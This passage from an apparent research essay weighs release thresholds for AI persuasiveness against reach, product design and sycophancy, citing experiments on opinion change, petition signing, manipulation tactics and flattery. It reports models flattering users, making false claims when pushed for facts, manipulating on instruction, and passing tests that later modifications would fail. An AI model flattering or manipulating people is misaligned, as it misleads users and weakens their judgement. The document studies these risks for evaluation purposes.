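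Rose concluded from this that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, which he called the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes how the paradox draws attention and money toward high-risk individuals, because the benefit to them is easier to see. Something similar could happen with a slanted assistant. Removing the slant would make almost no difference to any one user, so hardly anyone would complain or switch to a competitor.

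A capability threshold resembles the strategy of finding high-risk patients, since it singles out the exceptional model. Rose recommended both this and reducing everyone's exposure. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* reports growing evidence that small reductions in a whole population's cholesterol, blood pressure or smoking lead to substantially fewer deaths and cardiovascular events. The parallel with persuasion is imperfect because doctors can count heart attacks, while there is no agreed way to count the harm from a slight change of opinion. Rose also warned that a cause is hardest to identify when it affects everybody, because there is no unexposed group for comparison. This would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring an assistant that most of the population uses.

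*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a related idea to the collapse of civilization. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's imagined 2040, AI-driven propaganda has left people divided and distrustful. When a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, the distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and the crisis spreads to markets and eventually to war. The propaganda does its worst damage in combination with other problems, so adding up its separate effects would miss most of the harm.

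This thought experiment does not estimate probabilities, and the case against gating persuasion does not depend on so extreme a scenario. The thought experiment also does not support dropping tests. Kasirzadeh recommends that many specialised bodies monitor accumulative risks and that central oversight of advanced AI development address decisive ones. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that slow, interacting harms are too complex to predict by acknowledging the complexity and arguing that regulators need monitoring designed to detect early warning signs. Kasirzadeh concedes that such monitoring still needs significant development.

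The claims about design and distribution come instead from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The danger is in the web page it links to, which the model writing the email cannot access. They would therefore place most defences outside the model, such as in email filters, and use tests mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

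This argument applies well to influence campaigns, where someone can turn an accurate summary into propaganda by adding misleading context, but less well to the slanted assistant, which nobody is misusing. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and say that studying models makes sense for a different problem, people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice. The slanted assistant is closer to that problem. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

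Weidinger and colleagues offer a way to combine the two by dividing safety evaluation into three layers. The first covers the AI system's own capabilities and output, the second what happens to people who interact with it, and the third its impact on society, the economy and the environment. They note that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions but become noticeable at the level of society. They consider capability tests "critical, but insufficient".

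An experiment on persuasive effect belongs to the second layer because it needs human participants, but a developer can run it before release. Reach and net direction belong mostly to the third layer. Weidinger and colleagues allow evaluation at one layer to start without waiting for another. They suggest that forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies can give a first idea of a system's wider impact before deployment.

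Kommerskollegium's report comes closest to stating the formula in words. It describes risks that arise when minor, lawful design features repeatedly influence millions of people over a long time. In its example, one recommendation does no harm, but a million of them "optimised toward the same behavioural outcome" may. The recommendations must, on balance, push people in the same direction. According to the report, EU law has a gap here because it mostly depends on finding illegal content, a defective product or an identifiable victim.

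The report does not estimate how large these risks are. Most of its detailed examples concern recommendation systems such as social media feeds, not assistants. It also acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size of some of the effects it discusses, including filter bubbles, in which people increasingly encounter only views like their own. It therefore gives a reason to look for cumulative harm from assistants but little evidence that such harm has occurred. Its proposals include assessing behavioural risks in advance as well as monitoring them.

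### Whether the influences cancel

Jones and Bergen point out that persuasive text from both sides of a dispute might cancel out. Chance alone could produce most of this cancellation. If the slanted assistant changed 300,000 minds, each in a random direction, one side would typically end up only a few hundred people ahead. A large net effect needs a common cause that pushes many people the same way.

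A slant in a single popular assistant is a common cause because all of its users talk to the same model, whereas rival campaigns that use the same model do not share one. Kommerskollegium observes that language models give broadly similar responses to different users, unlike feeds that select content for each person. This is less true of assistants that remember past conversations and adapt to the user. When there is a common cause, changes of mind in opposite directions have to cancel almost perfectly for the problem to be small. For the slanted assistant to move fewer people on net than the strong persuader in the table, the changes would have to split more evenly than about 52 to 48.

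Sycophancy is a harder case. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values developers should build into AI, warns that even a 1% bias in each interaction toward telling users what they want to hear would measurably reduce the supply of accurate information across a population. But sycophancy would push supporters of a reform further toward it and opponents further away, so average opinion might barely change while the two groups moved apart.

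Whether opposite effects cancel depends on the harm. In a referendum, equal and opposite changes in votes leave the result unchanged. But if an assistant talks one patient out of a medicine they need and another into a medicine they don't need, it has harmed both. For harms of this kind, the total should count everyone who changed their mind for the worse, rather than the net change.

### Newspapers, search engines and the alternative to AI

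The same arithmetic applies to newspapers and search engines, so condemning an assistant for a slight effect on a large audience may seem to require condemning them too. The most-viewed link in the Facebook study, for example, was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline suggested that a vaccine had killed a healthy doctor, although the article itself said the cause of death was uncertain. According to MIT Sloan, it received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined.

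The law already treats size as a reason for extra duties, so accepting this arithmetic does not require banning newspapers. Kommerskollegium cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and audits from online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. The arithmetic would support similar duties for assistants better than it would support keeping them off the market.

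The objection does refute the simpler claim that influencing many people is harmful in itself. Public health campaigns are meant to influence many people, and Li and colleagues rightly insist that an assessment must specify an adverse outcome before calling a change harmful. But an assistant still differs from a newspaper in that rivals and critics can all read the same headline, whereas an assistant's slant is spread across private conversations that outsiders cannot compare. This is a good reason to let independent researchers study the assistant's replies.

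A related objection is that the alternative may be worse. People who don't ask an assistant will ask a friend, search the web or watch a video. Suppose an assistant leads 0.1% of its 300 million users to a false belief about a medicine, but the websites they would otherwise have read would have misled 0.3%. Then 600,000 fewer people hold the false belief because of the assistant. The formula should therefore use the difference between the assistant's effect and the effect of whatever it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison, which they call marginal risk, for decisions about releasing models. The numbers are difficult to estimate, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* calls for research on how often conversations with AI replace other persuasion rather than add to it.

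The right counterfactual baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release an assistant should ask what people would do without it, but to decide whether to correct a slant, it should compare the assistant with the same assistant minus the slant. On the second comparison, the company could still prevent the harm to the 300,000 people in the medicine example, and the existence of worse websites doesn't justify leaving the slant in place.

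### Why capability still matters

Knowing how persuasive a model is matters more when its audience is large, because the formula multiplies the effect by the number of users. Raising the slanted assistant's effect from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points would move another 300,000 people, while the same increase for the strong persuader with 100,000 users would move another 100.

Reach can nevertheless explain most of the difference in impact between products, because it ranges from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions, while the effects researchers measure in experiments usually vary much less. CIDRAP reports that in the Facebook study, differences in exposure almost entirely determined the final impact.

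The factors also affect one another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that conversation with AI is most persuasive when people stay engaged with arguments full of information, which may be the hardest condition to achieve outside an experiment. A model that scores high in the laboratory could therefore have a small audience in practice. But a more capable assistant may attract more users, who come for help with programming or homework and also ask it political and medical questions. In that case, capability increases reach even if the model is no more persuasive.

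Developers can also partly test net direction before release. They can ask a model the same disputed question thousands of times, in different wordings, and check whether the replies consistently favour one side. This requires no human participants, so it avoids most of the noise that makes small changes in opinion hard to detect. It would not show how many people would change their minds, but it could detect a slant whose effect on each person is too small to reach a threshold on persuasive effect. The arithmetic rules out a release gate based on effect alone, but developers could also base the gate on slant and expected audience.

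### Harms that are not sums

Some harms exist only at the level of the group. Suppose that half the members of a profession rate a theory at 30 out of 100 and half rate it at 70. They all start consulting the same assistant, and a year later everyone rates the theory at 50. The average is still 50, so an experiment that measured only the average would show no persuasive effect. Each person may have become more reasonable, but the profession has lost the disagreement that might have led someone to discover that the theory was wrong.

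Weidinger and colleagues list this kind of uniformity, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, among the risks that may emerge only when many people use a system. Kommerskollegium similarly worries that language models will present contested or uncertain knowledge as settled to very large numbers of people. A developer can check before release whether a model gives the same answer every time and whether it mentions serious alternatives. But how much this uniformity narrows opinion depends on how many people rely on the model and on the answers competing models give.

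Averages can also hide harm that falls on a few people. An average effect of 0.1 points might mean that every user has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled, or that the effect is 10 points among the most vulnerable 1% and zero among everyone else. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. If assistants' effects vary in the same way, a developer could measure the average accurately and still fail to identify the users who most need protection.

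The damage may not be proportional to the number of people affected. Changing how 300,000 people vote can decide an election with a margin of 200,000 votes, but not one with a margin of five million. The developer would have released the same model to the same number of users in both cases, and could not have known the margin when it ran its tests.

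## Controlled experiments on what makes a model persuasive

Researchers can measure persuasive effect better than the other factors in the formula, because they can randomly assign who talks to a model. To be useful for a release gate, though, the result has to be a property of the model, so it should change little if someone rewrites the instructions, changes the topic or trains the model a little further. It would also help if persuasiveness rose predictably with general capability, because a developer could then forecast when a model was likely to cross the threshold. In experiments so far, capability predicts persuasiveness fairly well across models that differ enormously in capability, but poorly among the most capable models, which are the ones that release gates are for.

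### Model size

In an early study of single messages, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and once a model could do both, extra size added little. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a similar pattern in another experiment, where the smallest model was worse than larger ones at making its language more persuasive when instructed to.

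Models have more room to become persuasive in conversations than in single written messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

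To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same basic training in conversation to open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.83 points to its persuasive effect. Across all the models in the study, the gain for each tenfold increase was 1.59 points.

Among models that companies had finished training by their own undisclosed methods, the gain was only 0.32 points, with a margin of error from -1.2 to +1.9. Size may still matter for these models, but other differences between them obscure its effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

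### Training, prompts and personal data

The study's most telling result comes from directly comparing two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released less than eight months apart. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, though the two are probably the same size. On the study's trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The difference must have come from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change was responsible, or whether the company noticed the effect.

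The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. The table sets those gains beside the others.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 points |
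| Training on conversations that had worked well | 0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A threshold check run only on the original Llama model would have missed about a third of the effect the model could have once this selection step was added.

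However, the small model relied on a predictor that was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, trained on data from tens of thousands of conversations with research participants. Anyone copying the method would need a capable model and a lot of data on real people changing their minds. Training the persuader to imitate 9,000 successful conversations is easier, but it made no detectable difference. Prompting is the better example of an easy gain, since anyone who can type an instruction can get it.

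Tailoring arguments to a person's views, age or politics helped little, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues note that other researchers found a larger benefit from matching messages to psychological profiles, and suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they personalised messages in different ways.

Newer models respond to the same prompt very differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment with 6,157 Americans in November 2025. Four models argued against each participant's existing view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers recorded whether participants supported the policy at all, so the effects roughly measure the percentage who changed their answer. Averaged over two prompts, the effects were 18.7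 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Claude also ranked first and Grok last in the researchers' earlier experiment with 12,988 participants. A threshold needs a stable ranking like this, but the ranking depends on averaging the prompts.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
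| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5 is the most persuasive model with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. The individual figures are imprecise, but the information prompt also weakened GPT-4.1 in the earlier experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. If the threshold for release had been 15 points, whether OpenAI could release GPT-5 would have depended on which prompt was used.

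Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the newer models outperformed campaign advertisements, while an older model had only matched them. But they did not compare persuasiveness with a measure of capability, and one of their own examples is evidence against their conclusion. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad expert-level exam, yet it was the least persuasive model overall.

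### Facts, length and speed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that much of this variation comes from the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The prompts and training methods that produced more of these claims were usually more persuasive too. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation across all the conditions tested, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

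According to Akbulut and colleagues, a study by Lin and colleagues also found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues add that the study covered three elections and 12 models, and tested the importance of facts by forbidding the models to use them. They caution that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would exaggerate how much the facts matter. In the conversations from their own study, citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion, while urging people to take concrete action was strongly associated with it.

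When models made more claims, they often made more false ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. A model told to make things up made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

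In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In text conversations about British policy, the models moved opinion by about 13 points, 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

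Much of the models' advantage came from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The models then only tied with debaters who had spent two days practising against them. The restriction changed more than the number of claims, so this result cannot prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

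It does support the claim that harm depends on product design. A company can change the length and speed of replies without changing the model, and here those settings affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would under the 2025 trend. If a model were approved after tests with short, slow replies, the company could then release it with other settings and a different level of persuasiveness.

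### Beliefs and actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but many of the harms people worry about require someone to act, for example by voting, paying or stopping a medicine. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

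The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 (0 means unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly). Across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

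Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed but needed prompting to sign. The experiments compared too few conditions to rule out a moderate link between the two effects. Even so, a developer that tested only for changes of opinion could easily approve a model that was unusually good at getting people to act.

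In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This is a similar warning about fraud, since con artists also try to get people to hand over money during a conversation, but the test was mild because the cause was good and participants could give at most £1.

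### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind's programme tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in several settings, so it can show how much a single model's score varies but not whether more capable models persuade better. Akbulut and colleagues ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first stated a preference, such as how they would divide an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then read one-sided information cards or had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In one version the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics.

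The table shows how many participants switched sides, out of those who initially opposed the side the cards or the model favoured.

| Topic | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Suppose a release gate blocked any model that, given a hidden goal, changed people's minds at a rate at least 10 points higher than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro would fail on policy and finance but pass on health, where it did no better than the cards. The model may still be able to persuade people about health. The health cards, which imitated reviews by other users, were unusually convincing, and the researchers suspect that safety training made the model stiff and repetitive. A gate would have to distinguish between these explanations, because a customer might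 be able to remove the effects of the safety training.

The instruction to manipulate reliably changed how many people switched sides on health, but not on finance or policy. The researchers counted the model's tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the model manipulated more on health or the same tactics worked better there. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because a person is already resisting. Still, a single count of all tactics would combine some that seem to work with others that seem to backfire.

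Effects on behaviour were smaller. On finance, 52% of people who read the cards invested part of a bonus in the strategy they had chosen, compared with 60% to 62% of those who talked to the model. On policy, the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%. On health, the model had no detectable effect on whether people gave up money for a trial of the supplement or asked to see an adviser.

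Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. For example, they were more willing to commit money or sign up for something on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the model had a stronger or weaker effect on Indian participants. Developers still have good reason to test in more than one country, since a threshold calibrated on British volunteers may not apply elsewhere.

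### Tests with simulated people

Experiments on this scale are slow and expensive, so some developers and researchers replace the human listener with another model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, whose latest version appeared in February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory had ten recent models try to change the opinion of a simulated voter. All ten succeeded in at least 82% of attempts, and seven in more than 90%. Any movement in the intended direction counted as success, which helps explain the high scores. All ten models would be stopped at a threshold of 80%, but none at 99%.

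In a second test, the models tried to manipulate a vote, and their scores ranged more widely, from 65% to 94%. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate on opinions but the highest on votes, and the rankings on the two tests had a correlation of only about 0.1. Another ByteDance model, with 36 billion parameters, succeeded in 92% of its attempts to manipulate the vote, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest score. A 90% threshold on this test would have blocked the small model and allowed the release of GPT-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that release thresholds stop the most capable systems.

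The score also depends on the listener. When Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a small model to resist persuasion, the average shift in its opinions fell by 62% against the same set of persuaders. This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, because testers will want to update the simulated voter as models improve, and each update will change what a given score means. The lab's earlier experiment with human participants found that more capable models were more persuasive, so the confusion may come partly from the simulation.

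*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of such tests. It covers nine published tests, all run on the same 15 models, from one with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive. In another, it plays a con artist who tries to talk a simulated person into donating money. The rankings differed too much for all nine tests to be measuring a single ability. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated.

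Most of that agreement came from the small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. A developer would need the answer for this group.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It ranked low on manipulation because it declined to play, refusing every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a code word. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when researchers asked it to argue for a false statement, it corrected the statement 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated listener in 91% of cases, compared with 63% for the median model.

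A low score on manipulation can therefore mean that a model is unable to manipulate people or that it is unwilling to. Unwillingness is reassuring for a company deciding whether its ordinary product is safe, but much less so if someone may steal the model, trick it into complying or retrain it. OpenAI runs its biological tests on a version that almost never refuses, and a test of persuasive ability would need the same. Refusals explain only part of the low correlation, because when Dementaviciute and colleagues left out direct refusals, the average rose only to 0.34.

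Models that did better on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following also tended to score higher on one test of honest persuasion, with a correlation of 0.90. On the test with false statements, the correlation was negative because the more capable models declined more often. A developer could use general capability instead of setting a threshold on the honest test, but would learn little about persuasion from either.

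### How long one conversation lasts

The formula also needs the share of the effect that persists. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured persistence over a longer period. In September 2026, 2,782 of its participants rated the same political issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The charity conversations no longer had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

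One conversation in March would thus do little to decide a November election, though the same conversation in the last week of October might matter a good deal. But the decline may not be steady. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months, whereas the follow-up found about 14%. The 60% and 14% figures come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts a long time. If people use an assistant every day, that small part could matter more than the initial effect, because it may be the part that accumulates.

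How long the effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Bengio and colleagues describe showed no such decline after two months. A person who has learned that a specific claim is false may have less reason to return to their earlier view than someone who has heard a good case for a tax reform. Since these tests take months, a developer would have to delay a finished model's release to complete one, or rely on results from an older model.

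### What paid experiments leave out

Researchers recruited nearly all these participants online and paid them. The conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long debating planning law with a chatbot outside a study. Their attention was at least partly voluntary, since people in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but stayed for seven on average. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, so this is weak evidence about who would start such a conversation unprompted.

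The measured effect also depends on the control group. Most of the experiments compare a persuasive conversation with one about a neutral topic, so they measure the effect of hearing one side's case, with no opposing arguments, rather than hearing nothing about the issue. Google DeepMind's information cards are closer to what people would otherwise see, and the model's apparent advantage on health disappeared when it was compared with them. A threshold of ten points is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the baseline.

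The stakes were also low, since participants were only asked to do things like sign a petition or give away part of a pound. They had no history with the models, and so none of the trust that people may develop in an assistant over months of useful answers. The researchers also nearly always told the models to persuade. An ordinary assistant may influence people without being told to, and studying that requires a different kind of experiment.

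Distraction and rival arguments should make persuasion weaker in everyday life than in the laboratory, but trust and repetition could make it stronger. So a developer can't correct for these gaps by dividing every laboratory result by the same number.

### Where a threshold could work

A release gate would be hardest to apply in the range where today's models already are. In the experiments, prompts, topics and reply lengths change a model's persuasive effect by several points, about as much as rival models differ from each other. Whether a model crossed a threshold of 12 or 15 points would therefore depend heavily on how the developer ran the test. Someone could also pass the test with a base model and add several points afterward through prompting or further training.

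A developer can reduce the second problem by testing the model at its most persuasive, as it would when testing for biological weapons risks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information in the study would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in a typical condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect would be 26.5 points. A test with an ordinary prompt would have missed about two-fifths of the possible effect. Testing for the maximum effect is more expensive, but a gate on the base model is still useful because a better base model gives anyone who modifies it a better start.

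The case for a gate is much stronger for a threshold far above the present range. On the 2025 trend, a model would need about 24 successive tenfold increases in computing power to move the average person by 50 points, so size alone will not produce a model that persuasive. But the trend cannot rule out a jump from another source, such as a method of persuasion that no earlier model used. It describes models available by May 2025, and the newer GPT-4o gained 3.5 points with no increase in size.

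So far no such jump has appeared in experiments with people. The average effect in the 2026 trials, about 13 points, is within the range researchers had already seen or estimated for early-2025 models, even though models had improved greatly in other abilities. Because the issues and conversations differed, this comparison could miss a moderate gain, but not a jump to 50 points. Dementaviciute and colleagues have since tested newer models, but only on simulated listeners.

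With a threshold that high, testers would not need to rank similar models or agree on the ideal prompt, and the test could be small enough to repeat for every major release. The test would have to include requests for money or secrets as well as questions about opinions, because a model that is ordinary at changing people's views could still be exceptionally good at getting them to act.

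## Experiments on product design and repeated use

In most experiments on persuasive conversation, researchers told a model to persuade a stranger it would never talk to again. People who use an assistant every day are using a product whose maker has chosen how warm it sounds, what it remembers and how it replies when they say goodbye. The most direct test of the design claim is to vary these choices while keeping the model the same.

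Most researchers who have made this comparison changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, which users usually don't see. A company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without training a new model.

### Flattery and personal conflicts

A sycophantic assistant can affect someone's judgement without telling them anything new. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the assistant replies that the user's behaviour was understandable, and the user feels more certain they were right and doesn't apologise.

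Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophantic replies are. The 11 models they tested approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

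The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. Effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

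The live conversations support the claim about product design, since the same model produced different results when given different instructions. But the experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral version of GPT-4o for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The model tends to validate users by default, and instructions alone did not prevent this, so they used a second pass to remove any remaining praise or agreement from each reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral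 version. The questions differed from those in the earlier experiments, but the result suggests that part of the earlier gap arose because the disapproving version prompted people to reconsider. If so, flattery does harm partly because the user misses a useful correction.

In the experiments with imagined conflicts, a warm, human-sounding reply affected people's judgement no more than a machine-like one with the same content. Telling people that an AI system wrote the reply did not reduce its effect on their judgement, although they trusted it less than when they thought a person had written it.

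### Flattery and other decisions

Sycophancy might also drive people with opposite leanings further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to share with another person. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one whose system prompt told it to be more sycophantic.

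The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart. The most likely explanation for the convergence is that the chatbot still told people things they had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made people somewhat more accurate.

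The more sycophantic prompt removed much of this benefit. People's choices ended up further apart than with the ordinary chatbot, but not detectably further apart than with no chatbot. This is a reason for companies to keep extra flattery out of their system prompts, but the experiment gives little reason to think that people would have decided better without an assistant.

These results may not extend to conflicts between friends, where an assistant has heard only one side and has few facts to add. The results may also differ for politics. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models did not change attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

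### Three or four weeks of use

Repeated use also matters for the exposure claim. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. One group had no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same GPT-4o model, about personal matters in which the chatbot's agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

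The sycophantic version changed one of the study's four main outcomes compared with the neutral version. People became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They did not become less intellectually humble, rate themselves more favourably than the average person, or feel less understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7) but spent no less time with others.

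The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and then persisted, so the study gives little sign of an effect that grows with each conversation. The shift could still matter in the long run, because friends and relatives are the people most likely to challenge bad advice from a chatbot, and someone who consults them less is less protected against it later. Three weeks is too short to show whether that happens.

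Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied a chatbot's personality more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding more of their vector made an open-weight Llama model friendlier and more eager for a relationship, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They created five versions this way without retraining the model, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

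At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. Much of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The warm versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship again, although four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

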